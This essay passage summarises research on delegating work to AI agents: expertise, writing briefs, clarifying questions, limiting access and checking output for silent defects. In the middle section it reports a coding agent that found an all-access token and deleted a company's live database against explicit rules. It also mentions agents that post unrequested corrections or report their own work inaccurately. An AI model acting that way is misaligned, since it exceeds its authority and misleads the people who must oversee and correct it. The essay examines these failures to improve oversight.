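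The main weakness is that the ratings of expertise and success come from the same transcript. Someone who asks Claude to run the tests will look more expert, because what people ask it to verify is one of the signs of expertise. If the tests pass, they also count as hard evidence of success. A user with the same knowledge who runs the tests in a separate window would look less expert and less successful. How well a session goes can also affect the expertise rating. If it goes badly for reasons unrelated to the user's expertise, Claude may correct the user repeatedly, which lowers the rating.

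Comparing similar tasks doesn't solve this, because the problem is in the ratings. Rating expertise from the opening message alone, or from the same person's other sessions, would help. So would measuring an outcome outside the transcript, such as whether anyone was still using the code a month later, but Anthropic acknowledges that it can't observe such outcomes. The link between expertise and success is plausible, and the gap in abandoned sessions is large, but the percentages don't show how much learning a subject would raise a person's success rate.

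### When expertise is measured before the work

Ma, Koedinger and colleagues (2026) avoided this problem in *Impact of Expertise and Trust on AI-assisted Work* by asking participants about their expertise before the session. Twenty designers, product managers, software engineers and data scientists at a large technology company reported their experience and confidence in seven areas of data science. They then had thirty minutes to do the same data-science task with the same agent. Ma and colleagues classed eight of them as experts and twelve as novices.

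The task, taken from a real hiring test, was to build a model that predicts which employees will leave a company. The instructions pointed out that the data didn't record who had left, so participants had to construct a stand-in. An agent given the whole task at once would typically define "likely to leave" using certain measurements and then predict it from those same measurements. This error, which statisticians call label leakage, produced a model that was over 90% accurate at reproducing the agent's definition but useless for predicting who would leave.

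The experts understood their work better than the novices did but finished less of it. They scored 51% on questions about what they had built, compared with 22% for the novices. Half of the novices produced a complete analysis that ran and gave example results, but only two of the eight experts did. The experts' analyses were somewhat more valid, 59% against 50% on the grading scheme, though with so few people that difference could easily be chance. Three of the eight experts scored zero on understanding, and all three had left most of the work to the agent.

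Of the 15 participants who built a model, 11 had label leakage in theirs. None of the 11 noticed it, and four were experts.

These results make the Claude Code study harder to interpret. If success had meant finishing the work, Ma and colleagues would have concluded that novices were better at working with agents. A saved code change is evidence that someone finished, and a user's statement that the result is right is evidence that they were satisfied. Participants who said beforehand that they trusted AI were much more confident in their output (rank correlation 0.68), but the graders did not rate that output any higher. Passing tests are stronger evidence that the work is correct, provided they cover the places where it could be wrong.

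Ma and colleagues also asked participants how involved they usually were when working with agents, and compared the answers with their involvement in the session. The novices overestimated their involvement by about one level on a five-level scale. Seven of the twelve reported more involvement than they showed, and none reported less. The unfamiliar task may explain part of the difference, since the question was about their usual work. Still, an employer who surveys staff on how carefully they supervise agents is likely to get overestimates, especially from those who know the subject least.

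The study was small, took place in one company and gave people only half an hour. Ma and colleagues present their findings as hypotheses for larger studies to test.

### Domain knowledge or technical training?

Anthropic's results suggest that people don't need to be programmers to program with an agent. In sessions that produced code, people in software occupations reached verified success 34% of the time and everyone else 29%. With partial successes included, the figures were 89% and 88%. The ten largest occupational groups were all within seven points of the software group. Managers did slightly better than software engineers, perhaps because management skills transfer to directing agents, or because managers are more likely to confirm in writing that they got what they asked for.

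But occupation is a crude measure of technical knowledge. A lawyer who chooses to use a programming agent probably knows more about computers than most lawyers do. People also bring projects from their own field, so a lawyer writing a script to find missing clauses has the advantage of knowing what a contract should contain.

Thorgeirsson, Weidmann and Su (2026), in *Computer Science Achievement and Writing Skills Predict Vibe Coding Proficiency*, tested technical knowledge directly. They gave 100 university students in Zurich a computer science test, a general reasoning test and an essay to write. Each student also built three small web applications by describing them to an agent, without seeing the code. The students first tried a sample application, so everybody had the same information about what to build. A grader then scored the applications without knowing who had built them.

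Performance correlated with computer science achievement (r = 0.39) and writing skill (r = 0.29). Controlling for general reasoning ability reduced the computer science correlation to 0.28, which was still significant, and the writing correlation to 0.19, which was not (p = 0.066). Computer science achievement predicted performance even though the students had no code to read or edit. Together the two skills explained about 21% of the variation in performance.

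I think the two sets of results are compatible.

In the Zurich study, a sample application showed every student what to build, so scores could depend only on how well they got the agent to build it. In real Claude Code sessions, users have to decide what the program should do, and knowing the subject helps them decide. The students' agent also ran on Claude Sonnet 4, a model from May 2025, and newer models may need less technical help.

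Experienced programmers seem to use their training mostly to stay in control of agents. *Professional Software Developers Don't Vibe, They Control* (2025) covers 13 observed developers and 99 survey respondents, all with at least three years of professional experience. They planned the work, supervised it actively, gave agents only a few tasks at a time and didn't use them for complex tasks or core business logic. The study describes how these developers work but doesn't test whether their methods produce better software.

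Outside software, the question is largely open. Shao and colleagues covered ten economic sectors but had too few sessions to compare groups of workers within them. An accountant reconciling invoices probably needs little computer science if the agent works with ordinary spreadsheets, and somewhat more if the agent writes a script that will run every month.

The value of practice is also less clear than the CollabSkill survey suggests. Among the Zurich students, those who used language models most often did worse at building applications (r = −0.258, p = 0.010). But Thorgeirsson and colleagues admitted only students who had already used language models for programming, whereas the freelancers' survey also allowed for people who had barely heard of them. Some familiarity may help beginners, while very frequent use may add nothing or may be more common among weaker students. Frequent users also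 wrote worse essays, which fits the explanation that weaker students use the models more. Neither study can show the effect of practice, because neither assigned people to practise.

### Is skill with AI different from skill alone?

Someone who does well with an agent might be good at the task rather than at working with agents. To separate the two, Riedl and Weidmann (2026), in *Quantifying Human-AI Synergy*, analysed data on 667 people and 396 multiple-choice questions in mathematics, physics and moral reasoning. Participants answered questions first alone and then with a chatbot. The statistical model accounted for the difficulty of each question, which CollabSkill does not, and estimated each person's ability when working alone and when working with AI.

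People working alone answered 55.5% of questions correctly. Using GPT-4o, which scored 71% by itself, raised their accuracy by about 24 percentage points. The much weaker Llama-3.1-8B, which scored 39% by itself, raised it by 16 points. People also improved on questions the chatbot couldn't answer alone, so they weren't just copying its answers.

Solo ability and ability with AI had a correlation of 0.34. In a subgroup who answered six questions alone instead of three, which gives a better measure of solo ability, the correlation was 0.64. The higher figure is probably closer to the truth, and it implies that solo ability accounts for about 40% of the variation in ability with AI. People who perform best alone are therefore likely to do well with AI, but some will fall behind colleagues who were weaker without it.

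AI also narrowed the differences in performance between people. The variance fell by 59%, so the typical distance from the average shrank by about a third. Part of this is a ceiling effect, since people who already answer most questions correctly have little room to improve.

Riedl and Weidmann then examined what the better collaborators did. Language models rated each person's messages for signs of *theory of mind*, the ability to reason about what someone else knows and intends. For example, a user might notice that a chatbot lacks a piece of information and supply it. People with higher ratings did better with AI, but the ratings did not reliably predict how well they did alone.

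A rating based on someone's messages could merely reflect that those messages were good, the same risk of circularity as in the Claude Code study. Riedl and Weidmann reduced this risk by comparing the quality of the chatbot's responses on each question with a rating of the person's messages on all the other questions. The ratings were still related to response quality, but the study was observational, so some other trait could explain both. The ratings are also hard to validate, because individual human raters agreed poorly with one another.

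Their analysis of an older experiment reveals a further problem in measuring this skill. In that experiment, 1,621 people received fixed advice from an AI and couldn't ask it questions. On every question where the advice was wrong, they did worse than people working alone. They also differed in how readily they deferred to the AI almost as much as they differed in the quality of their own judgment. A person who accepts all the advice will look skilled when the AI is usually right and careless when it isn't. A test of skill with AI therefore has to include enough wrong advice to distinguish deference from judgment.

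An experiment on leadership comes closer to the role of directing agents than multiple-choice questions, which are very different from delegating two days of work. In *Measuring Human Leadership Skills with Artificially Intelligent Agents*, Weidmann, Xu and Deming (2025) asked 249 people to lead six teams of three people and six of three AI agents running on GPT-4o. Each team had to solve puzzles such as finding the fault in a machine. The clues were spread among the members, who could talk only to the leader, so the leader had to question them, combine the clues and decide on an answer.

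The researchers assigned leaders to human teams at random, so if a leader's teams kept doing well, the leader was probably the cause. Leaders' scores with people and with AI agents correlated at 0.67, or 0.81 after correction for measurement error. Controlling for skills such as typing speed and solving similar puzzles alone lowered the corrected correlation to 0.69. People who lead human teams well therefore tend to lead AI teams well on this task, only partly because they are better at puzzles.

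Good leaders of both kinds of team asked more questions and had more back-and-forth with their followers, but they didn't write more words overall. They also scored higher on tests of reasoning, recognising emotions and making economic decisions. Age, gender and education made no difference. In these puzzles the followers held clues that the leader needed, whereas CollabSkill's workers could give the agent all the files at the start. This may be why back-and-forth mattered here when the number of messages didn't matter in CollabSkill.

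Weidmann and colleagues designed the AI version of the test mainly as a cheaper way to measure how well someone leads people, at $23 per participant instead of $114. The results support the idea that some management skill carries over to agents, particularly skill at drawing out information. The test doesn't measure how well someone assesses agents' work, because the AI followers supplied clues and the leader produced the answer. No follower returned finished work with something missing, so a leader could get a top score without ever checking an agent's work.

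## Why does a poorly scoped task produce poor work?

In the CollabSkill sessions, every behaviour that went with a better score involved writing instructions. This is probably because an agent has to decide for itself whatever its instructions leave out. Suppose the finance analyst is on leave when the November invoices come in, and a colleague takes over. The colleague's whole brief is "Reconcile the November invoices and fix any errors."

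### How a gap in the brief becomes an error in the result

That sentence leaves at least ten choices open:

- whether "November" refers to the date on the invoice or the day it arrived
- whether to include subfolders
- which details must agree for an invoice to match an order
- how small a difference to ignore
- how to treat credit notes
- whether "fix" means drafting a correction or posting it
- which day's exchange rate to use for foreign invoices
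- what to do when a supplier bills one order in several parts
- what to do with a scan that is too faint to read
- whether two suppliers with nearly the same name are one company

If the agent doesn't ask about these, it guesses, usually plausibly. For example, it might convert foreign invoices at the month-end exchange rate instead of the invoice-date rate the company uses. Most foreign invoices then differ from the ledger by a few dollars. The agent lists them as mismatches and drafts a correction for each. It also takes "fix" as permission to post, so it changes forty entries that were right. It makes no other mistakes. Its report gives the number of corrections but doesn't mention exchange rates, so the colleague thinks it fixed forty errors and has no reason to suspect that a single guess produced them all.

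*What Did the Agent Actually Do?* (Sun, Yan and colleagues, 2026) studies choices of this kind in software work. One example is a task document for comparing AI models on a test. If it omits the rule for scoring unanswered questions, the agent's choice of rule can reverse the ranking. Suppose model A answers 80 of 100 questions and gets 60 right, while model B answers all 100 and gets 65 right. B wins by 65% to 60% if unanswered questions count as wrong, but A wins by 75% to 65% if they are excluded. Both rules are defensible, and someone who sees only the ranking can't tell which one the agent used.

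Small chances of a wrong guess add up quickly. Suppose the agent guesses each of the ten choices as the colleague intended 90% of the time, and the guesses are independent. The chance that all ten match is

0.9¹⁰ ≈ 0.35, or about 35%.

If the colleague settles six of the choices in advance, the agent has to guess only four, and the chance rises to

0.9⁴ ≈ 0.66, or about 66%.

The 90% is an assumption, and real guesses are rarely independent. An agent that finds an old reconciliation in the folder may copy all of its conventions and so get most of the choices right or most of them wrong. In the extreme case, one guess decides all ten choices, and the chance of a full match is 90%.

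Some choices are also much easier to guess than others. If the agent gets each of six choices right 98% of the time and each of the other four, which depend on the company's habits, only 70% of the time, the chance that all ten match is about 21%. Settling the six easy ones in the brief raises that chance to 24%, while settling the four hard ones raises it to 89%. The colleague should use the brief mainly for things that a competent outsider would get wrong.

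Better models can only partly solve this problem. Suri, Mathur and colleagues, in *Structured Uncertainty guided Clarification for LLM Agents*, distinguish uncertainty about what the user wants from the model's uncertainty in its own predictions. A better model should have less of the second kind. It can also work out more of what the user wants from the files, but only if they contain the answer. If nothing in the folder shows whether the company treats two similarly named suppliers as one, even an excellent model has to guess or ask.

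### Do agents ask about what is missing?

*Ambig-SWE* (Vijayvargiya, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) tested this with 500 real problem reports from SWE-bench Verified, a standard set of programming tasks. A language model cut each report down to a vague summary. Agents then tried the tasks with the full report, only the summary, or the summary and a simulated user they could question. A second language model played the user. It answered from the full report and replied that it didn't have the information if the report didn't cover the question. Automated tests determined whether each repair worked.

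Agents given only the summary, with no instruction about questions, did not ask any. When they were required to ask questions, all six models solved more tasks, with relative gains of up to 74%. Claude Sonnet 4 reached 89% of its full-report success rate, and Llama 3.1 70B reached 54%. Questions made up for much of the missing detail, but every model still did significantly better when it had the full report from the start.

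Those instructions told the agents that the user was holding back details. In another experiment, Vijayvargiya and colleagues randomly gave agents either the full report or the summary and left them to judge whether they needed to ask. Told to ask if anything was unclear, Claude Sonnet 4 failed to ask in 44% of the cases with missing details and asked unnecessarily in 8% of the others. Those figures fell to 18% and 3% with a stronger instruction, which said that its success depended on having all the relevant details. But Qwen 3 Coder never asked, whatever the wording, and Llama 3.1 70B, when encouraged to ask, did so more than 90% of the time, whether or not details were missing. Inviting questions in a brief takes one sentence and may help a lot, but the brief may be incomplete even if the agent asks nothing.

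The models also differed in what they asked. Claude Sonnet 4 explored the code first, then asked about things it couldn't find there, such as an example of a failing input, averaging about four questions per task. Qwen 3 Coder, when forced to ask, asked about six questions immediately, some of which the code could have answered, and got only slightly more information. Asking didn't save the agents any work, however. Claude Sonnet 4 took 75 steps on average when it could ask and 65 when it couldn't.

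These results probably don't carry over exactly to a finance department. The simulated user answered at once and was probably more cooperative than a busy colleague. The summaries left out more technical detail than real users' vague reports usually do, which would exaggerate the harm. But the original problems may have been in some models' training data, allowing those models to fill in the missing details, which would hide some of the harm. All six models date from 2025 or earlier.

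A later experiment suggests that agents miss gaps in a task partly because they look for them while trying to complete it. In *Ask or Assume?*, Edwards and Schuster (2026) used one agent to detect missing information and another to write the code. The pair solved 69.4% of vague versions of the same kind of task, compared with 61.2% for a single agent, both using Claude Sonnet 4.5. The pair asked few questions about simple tasks and more about complex ones. Someone with an ordinary agent could try something similar by asking it to list unclear points before it starts work, though this experiment doesn't show how well that would work.

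There is less evidence from outside programming. *Uncertainty-Aware Clarification in LLM Agents with Information Gain* covers agents that search databases, modify orders and book services, tasks in which a wrong guess can lead directly to a wrong action. It proposes training agents by rewarding questions that narrow what the user wants, instead of questions that merely sound fluent or polite.

### Choosing what to delegate

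Even a very good brief can't make every job suitable for an agent. Tomašev and colleagues consider whether someone can check the result, whether someone can undo it, and how serious a failure would be. All three can differ a great deal between jobs in the same finance department.

| Job | Can someone check it? | Can someone undo it? | Cost of an error | Sensible arrangement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
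| Matching invoices to orders | Yes, against the documents | Yes, since nothing changes in the ledger | Low if someone checks | Delegate |
| Drafting corrections | Yes | Yes, until someone posts them | Low | Delegate, and have a person post them |
| Posting corrections | Yes | With some effort | Moderate | Delegate small amounts once the agent has a good record |
| Paying suppliers | Yes | Often not | High | Require a person's approval for each payment |
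| Choosing which suppliers to press over late credits | Hardly, since it depends on each relationship | Not once the email has gone | Moderate | Have the agent collect the facts and a person decide |

Tomašev and colleagues propose splitting hard-to-check work until someone can verify the result of each part, and delegating only those parts. For instance, an agent could list every late credit with its amount and age, and the analyst could check that list against the ledger before deciding whom to call. They also suggest a lower limit on task size, because delegating also takes time. Writing a brief for a two-minute correction, for example, wastes time. They don't report an experiment comparing their proposed design with simpler ways of choosing what to delegate.

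The decision should also depend on the agent's record on the same kind of task. Tomašev and colleagues point out that an agent could build a good reputation by accepting only easy jobs. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), which covers coding agents that do AI research tasks inside the company, shows how much results can vary even within one line of work. According to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026), OpenAI estimates that these agents succeed without human help 79% of the time at monitoring training runs, the long computations that produce a model. They succeed 25% of the time at writing inference and serving code, the software that runs a finished model for its users. A manager who had seen the agents only monitor training runs would greatly overestimate how well they write this code.

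Success also depends on the length of the task. OpenAI's estimated success rate rose from 23% in March to 46% in October on tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours. A failed attempt in March was therefore a poor reason to do the same job by hand in October. OpenAI made these estimates for its own work, so they don't predict how well an agent will handle invoices.

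Longer tasks can still be better to delegate, even though they fail more often, because they leave more time for instructing the agent and checking its work. The earlier rule that A must be smaller than pH allows up to about 1.4 hours for instructing, waiting and checking on a three-hour job with a 46% success rate, and up to 2.1 hours on a six-hour job with a 35% success rate.

### Rewriting the brief

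People who use agents a lot already write longer instructions for them than for colleagues. In *Compass vs Railway Tracks*, Petridis, Liu and colleagues (2026) asked 16 professionals at their own institution, all experienced with AI, to choose a project that would take months. Each spent twenty minutes describing it for a human colleague and twenty describing it for an AI. The descriptions for people averaged 175 words and mostly gave a goal and a reason to care about it, like a compass. Those for the AI averaged 346 words and set out how to reach the goal, like railway tracks.

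All 16 participants told the AI exactly what to produce, and eight told it where to look for information. One of them, planning a home renovation, listed city departments and online forums to consult. He would have given a person only the first two paragraphs of his instructions, because anyone worth hiring would know to go to the planning department. Another participant worried that an AI told to "use a database" would pick a powerful one that was very hard to maintain, whereas a colleague would understand that the project needed something simple.

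Nobody gave these descriptions to an agent, so the study shows what experienced users believe agents need, but not whether the extra 171 words would have improved the work.

For the invoices, the colleague could replace the one-line brief with the following.

| Part | Wording |
|---|---|
| Outcome | Produce a table of all supplier invoices dated in November, showing whether each one matches an order and a ledger entry on supplier, order number and amount. List every mismatch. |
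| Context | The auditors will trace each mismatch to its document. A credit note reduces what we owe and is not a duplicate invoice. I have attached the list of suppliers that send two copies. |
| Exclusions | Ignore differences under a dollar. Leave out invoices with dates in other months, even if they arrived in November. |
| Authority | You may read the folder, its subfolders and the ledger. Draft corrections but do not post them. Do not contact suppliers. |
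| Acceptance criteria | Every file in the folder and its subfolders appears exactly once, either in the table or in a list of files left out. Every mismatch has a reference to the document that shows it. The report lists any rule you had to choose yourself. |
| Points for checking back | Before you start, list anything that is unclear. Stop and ask if no rule here covers a case, or if one decision would affect more than five invoices. |

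The new brief defines "November" and "fix", and specifies how to handle subfolders and credit notes, which details must match, and what size of difference to ignore. Several of these instructions come from what went wrong in October. That month's brief also required every invoice to appear exactly once, but the agent missed a subfolder. Requiring a list of excluded files makes such an omission easier to catch, because the included and excluded files should add up to the total in the folder.

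The exclusions prevent extra work that looks helpful. Without them, an agent that comes across an October invoice might reconcile it a second time.

Asking the agent to list the rules it chose itself can reveal guesses that the report would otherwise leave out. If the agent used the month-end exchange rate, it can include that in the list, and the colleague can spot the mistake in seconds. The list may still be incomplete, because agents don't always report their own work accurately. A careful colleague would still recalculate one foreign invoice if the list didn't mention an exchange rate.

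The brief doesn't cover exchange rates, orders billed in parts, illegible scans or suppliers with similar names, because the colleague probably won't think of these before they come up in the documents. The points for checking back are meant for such cases. If each guess has a 90% chance of being right, as before, an agent that guessed all four would get them all right about 66% of the time. If it asked about two and guessed the other two, the chance would rise to 81%.

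Participants in a study by Petridis and colleagues wanted several kinds of check-in. One participant wanted a progress document updated every 24 hours. Another, planning a literature review, required the AI to get approval for its search criteria before searching. When an agent can finish a job within an hour, a condition for checking in, such as "more than five invoices", is more useful than a schedule, because the work might be over before the first scheduled report. The condition also keeps the agent from asking the colleague about every faint scan.

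### Limiting access as well as giving instructions

An agent may still be able to take an action that its brief forbids. On 24 April 2026, a coding agent deleted the live database of PocketOS, which mainly works with car rental businesses. *'Rogue' AI agent from Cursor goes haywire, deletes company's entire database* (Leib, 2026) reports that the deletion took about nine seconds and led to 30 hours of chaos. The agent was Cursor, reportedly running Claude Opus 4.6, according to AI Incident Database's *Railway API*. It was working in a staging environment, a separate copy of the system for trying out changes.

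Railway, the company that hosted the database, published an account by Abdelwahab, one of its staff, titled *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*. According to Abdelwahab, nobody had asked the agent to delete anything. While trying to fix an unrelated problem, it treated a deletion as a reasonable step. It found an access token (a stored key that lets software log in) on the user's machine and used it to send Railway the delete command.

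That token gave access to everything in the customer's account, although Railway also offers tokens that cover a single project. Railway's website would have delayed the same deletion by 48 hours, giving the customer time to undo it, but commands sent directly by software took effect at once. The deletion also made the backups look unavailable. Railway later recovered the data and extended the 48-hour delay to direct commands.

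PocketOS had apparently given the agent written rules. According to Particle News' *AI agent wipes PocketOS database and backups in 9 seconds*, the agent later admitted in writing that it had guessed instead of verifying and had broken explicit rules against destructive actions without approval. An agent's explanation is weak evidence of why it acted, but the rules didn't prevent the deletion, and a token restricted to the staging environment would have. Railway has an interest in how customers divide the blame, yet Abdelwahab concedes that Railway's design made the overly powerful token the easiest one to create.

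An agent usually follows a written rule, but it can misread the rule, lose track of it during a long session or decide that it doesn't apply. A login without delete permission prevents deletion every time. For high-stakes work, Tomašev and colleagues therefore recommend giving an agent access only while the task lasts, and only to particular operations, such as reading certain rows of a database. If the agent passes part of the job to another agent, it should pass on only the access needed for that part.

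For the invoices, this means giving the agent its own ledger login that can read entries and save drafts but cannot post. The colleague should also look for ways around the limits. Blocking the payment tool achieves little if the agent can use the browser on a computer with a saved password for the company's bank. PocketOS's agent did its damage with a key it happened to find.

Delaying an agent's changes gives people time to undo mistakes that access limits don't prevent. If corrections stay in draft until the next morning, someone can discard a bad batch before it reaches the books. One incident isn't enough to tell how often agents exceed their scope, but a restricted login takes a few minutes to set up and can prevent damage that takes days to repair.

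### When working in stages beats a longer brief

Detailed briefs take time to write, and some of the detail may be wrong. If the colleague tells the agent to match each invoice to exactly one order, it may report every invoice that covers two orders as a mismatch. A capable agent that chose its own method might have noticed that some invoices cover two orders and matched them correctly. Petridis and colleagues expect step-by-step instructions to become less necessary as AI gets better at inferring what people mean. Some of their participants already worried about restricting the AI too much. One who demanded daily updates also told the AI to explore as widely as it saw fit.

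This is a good argument against prescribing the method, but a weaker one against stating the outcome, the limits on authority or the company's conventions. An agent may know far more than the colleague about comparing two lists and still have no way of knowing that the company ignores differences under a dollar. It is usually best to be exact about the outcome, limits and conventions and leave the method open, unless the method matters, as when auditors insist on a particular procedure. The experiments with vague tasks don't show how much excess detail harms the work, because they only removed necessary detail.

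A more serious difficulty is that people often don't know what they want until they see a draft. Several of Petridis's participants said so and disliked having to commit to everything in advance. One compared it to steering a Mars rover, where each command takes 18 minutes to have an effect. A longer brief doesn't help, because nobody has thought of the missing requirement yet. The finance director may have approved the table's layout and still realise, on seeing the table, that the freight charges need their own column.

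Petridis and colleagues propose two kinds of early result for such cases. A *rough draft* shows what the finished work would look like, either by outlining the whole or by completing a small part. A *test run* puts a small amount of material through every step, which reveals problems with the process as well as the product. In their example, an agent preparing a literature review first handles only a few papers, and the user discovers that it can't access an important library. They haven't built or tested either idea.

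For the invoices, the colleague could pick ten documents, including a faint scan, a credit note, a foreign invoice and an order billed in parts, and have the agent process them through to draft corrections. Ten ordinary invoices would reveal much less. The colleague would probably then catch the wrong exchange rate on one invoice instead of forty. The test should use copies, or a login that cannot post, so that mistakes have no real consequences.

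A test run saves time on average when c is less than qR, where c is the hours the run takes, q is the probability that it exposes a misunderstanding, and R is the hours that misunderstanding would otherwise take to fix. For example, a half-hour test that could prevent four hours of rework meets this condition if it exposes such a misunderstanding more than one time in eight.

Working in stages is therefore most useful when the job is new, when an early choice shapes everything after it, or when the person would recognise a good result but can't describe one. It is less useful when the requirements are clear and stable, because each stage interrupts the person and delays the agent. It also can't replace limits on access, because an agent can delete a database at any stage. Once the November test run has settled the exchange rate and the other open questions, the colleague can add the answers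 to the brief. In December the analyst could run the whole job in a single stage, unless the company has changed its agent or taken on suppliers who bill in a new way.

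## Why do people miss defects in an agent's output?

A better brief makes mistakes less likely, but someone still has to check the finished table. In October the analyst could easily have read the whole table and approved it with twelve invoices missing. People often make this mistake, and many are confident that they have checked.

### What makes a check informative

Looking an output over means reading it for anything that seems wrong, while verifying it requires *diagnostic* evidence, meaning evidence that would be different if the work were wrong. A tidy table is poor evidence that the agent opened every file, because an agent that skipped some would produce one too.

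Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability, shows how much a passed check is worth:

odds of a defect afterwards = odds before × (chance of passing with the defect ÷ chance of passing without it).

Suppose the analyst thinks there is a 20% chance that the agent left out some files, which is odds of 0.25. Suppose also that a complete table looks fine on a read-through 95% of the time and an incomplete one 90% of the time. If the table looks fine, the odds fall to 0.25 × 0.90/0.95 ≈ 0.24, which is a 19% chance of missing files. The analyst probably feels much more reassured than a one-point drop justifies. Counting the files is a stronger check because an incomplete table fails it unless duplicate rows make up the difference, so a matching count brings the chance of missing files close to zero.

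But each check detects only certain errors. The row count doesn't reveal the problem with the credit note that the agent marked as a duplicate, because that row is present.

| Check | Result if the work is wrong | Errors it can reveal |
|---|---|---|
| Read the table through | It usually still looks tidy | Blank cells, absurd amounts |
| Ask the agent whether it covered everything | It often confirms anyway | Few |
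| Compare the totals | They can agree if two errors cancel out | Some wrong amounts |
| Count the files and the rows | The numbers differ | Missing invoices |
| Open the document behind every "duplicate" | The document contradicts the label | Misclassified credit notes |
| Recalculate one foreign invoice | The amount differs | A wrong exchange rate |

### An experiment with silent defects

For *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) first interviewed 12 students and professionals who regularly used generative AI. The interviewees said they checked less when the stakes were low, when they were in a hurry, or when the AI had been doing well. Several checked only whether the final result worked. Some did this deliberately, but others realised it only afterwards, including one who found that the AI had cited an article that didn't exist.

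In the experiment that followed, 36 people with at least basic Python skills each produced six short programs with a coding agent. The researchers made the agent's first version correct in two tasks, silently defective in two, and visibly defective in two. Participants could hand in a program only after it passed a supplied set of tests. The silently defective programs passed these tests, while the visibly defective ones failed and came with a comment explaining the problem. The instructions warned everyone that the tests covered only basic functionality.

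In one task, similar to the invoice job, the program had to add up each member's approved charges, subtract refunds and leave out cancelled charges, but the agent's version ignored refunds. Rerunning the supplied example or testing a cancelled charge wouldn't necessarily reveal the error. Testing a charge followed by an equal refund would, because the total should be zero but the faulty program returns the full charge.

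Participants fixed 28 (39%) of the 71 silent defects for which the study has results. The rate ranged from 8% for a program that merged overlapping class times to 75% for the refunds, so the average depends heavily on which defects the researchers chose. In 34 (79%) of the 43 tasks where the defect remained, participants rated their confidence that the program met every requirement at 4 or 5 out of 5.

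Beginners in Python fixed 17% of the silent defects, intermediate programmers 39% and advanced programmers 57%. These percentages are rough because there were only six beginners and seven advanced programmers, but the trend was statistically significant. Experience with AI agents had no detectable relationship with success, so people who often delegate work to agents had apparently not become better at catching the agents' mistakes.

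Dissanayake and colleagues also traced how far each person's checking got.

| How far the checking got | Tasks |
|---|---|
| Relied on the supplied tests alone | 6 |
| Made only generic checks | 23 |
| Tested a plausible risk, but not the one that mattered | 5 |
| Produced a result that exposed the defect, but misread it | 5 |
| Recognised the defect, but didn't manage to fix it | 4 |
| Fixed the defect | 28 |

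In 65 of the 71 tasks, participants did some checking beyond the required tests, but often the check was generic, such as rerunning the supplied example or asking the agent to "check" its code without saying what to look for. Checks like these can produce the same result whether or not the program handles refunds properly. Five people used a better method and tested a plausible risk, but the risk was irrelevant, so the test couldn't reveal the defect. Another five had the evidence on the screen but didn't understand what it meant.

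Participants fixed the defect in 26 of the 35 tasks where they produced a result that revealed it, and in 2 of the 36 where they didn't. Better programmers are probably better at both revealing defects and fixing them, so the gap overstates how much a good test would help a weak programmer. But it suggests that most people who miss a defect never think of the test that would expose it.

Participants averaged 10.8 minutes on tasks where they caught the defect and 5.8 minutes on the others, but checking for longer may help less than this gap suggests, because some of the extra time presumably went into repairs. The second round of three tasks is more informative. Before it, participants saw how their first three programs had done. They were no more likely to make extra checks than before (about 92% in both rounds), yet they fixed 51% of the silent defects instead of 28%, because more of their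 checks addressed the requirements and they interpreted the results better. Either the feedback or the practice could explain this improvement.

The programs were short and nothing depended on them. One participant said the tasks felt low-stakes and that more serious work would get more checking. Professionals may therefore do better on work that matters to them, although real projects are much larger and harder to inspect.

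### Work that looks finished

Agents' errors are hard to notice partly because the output around them looks professional. *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf*, a 2026 taxonomy of failures, includes 152 incidents in which nobody noticed an error before it affected later work or other people. In 114 of them, the agent delivered an output that contained the error but looked the same as a correct one. In the other 38, the agent carried the error into its next steps. Reported incidents aren't a random sample. In one of them, an agent made by Lovable, a company whose product builds applications from descriptions, wrote a login check with reversed logic, which blocked authorised people and admitted everyone else. More than 170 applications went live with the flaw, and one of them exposed 18,697 user records.

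People also seem to question the AI less when it produces an artifact, such as a document, a program or an interactive tool. Anthropic's AI Fluency Index (2026) examined 9,830 conversations with Claude from one week in January 2026, about 12% of which produced an artifact. A language model checked each conversation for the same 11 behaviours as in the CollabSkill study.

| Behaviour | Difference when the AI produced an artifact (percentage points) |
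|---|---|
| Clarifying the goal | +14.7 |
| Specifying a format | +14.5 |
| Giving examples | +13.4 |
| Refining the work over several exchanges | +9.7 |
| Identifying missing context | −5.2 |
| Checking facts | −3.7 |
| Questioning the AI's reasoning | −3.1 |

In artifact conversations, users put more effort into directing the work and less into questioning it. Short conversations probably don't explain this, because artifact conversations had more refinement, and across the whole sample, people who refined the work were 5.6 times as likely to question Claude's reasoning as people who didn't.

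Other explanations are harder to rule out. As in CollabSkill, the log omits checks made elsewhere, such as running a program or showing a report to a colleague. People may also ask for artifacts in work where facts matter less, such as designing a web page. Anthropic acknowledges both possibilities, and the study can't show that a polished appearance causes people to check less. In the programming experiment, where the researchers could see what participants did outside the chat, most people tested the product, but in ways that didn't expose the defect.

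### How success lowers scrutiny

*Automation complacency* is reduced monitoring of a system that usually works. A 2010 review by Parasuraman and Manzey, as summarised in *The inattentional gap in task conditioned AI models* (2026), treats it as people giving less attention to whatever the machine is handling. One user whom Dissanayake and colleagues interviewed described examining the AI's work at first, then deciding that it was doing a good job and leaving it to work on its own.

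Checking a reliable agent less closely is sensible, but silent defects distort the record on which people base that decision. Suppose that one monthly reconciliation in five contains a silent defect, and that the analyst catches 39% of them, as participants did in the experiment. If no defect comes to light later, the chance that the analyst notices nothing wrong for a whole year is

(1 − 0.2 × 0.39)¹² ≈ 0.38, or 38%.

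An analyst who caught every defect would have only a 7% chance of such a year. So a clean record is weak evidence that the agent is reliable, unless the checks would have found its mistakes.

A visible failure may restore people's attention, but perhaps only briefly. When a silent defect came immediately after a visible failure, participants fixed it in 12 of 24 tasks. When one correct program came between the two, they fixed it in 1 of 11. The second figure comes from only six people, and Dissanayake and colleagues call the result suggestive. If it holds up, an analyst who finds an error in the October table will be alert for the rest of October but much less so by December.

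### Four ways to get diagnostic evidence

It helps to set criteria before reading an agent's output, because people's standards tend to shift towards whatever is in front of them. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026) watched 12 employees of a large technology company use an agent that operates a web browser. One of them asked for all the tuna appetisers on a recipe site, noticed that the agent had found only five of six, and decided that this was "probably good enough". That may be fine for recipes, but for invoices, a requirement set in advance that every file appears exactly once makes it harder to justify accepting 400 out of 412.

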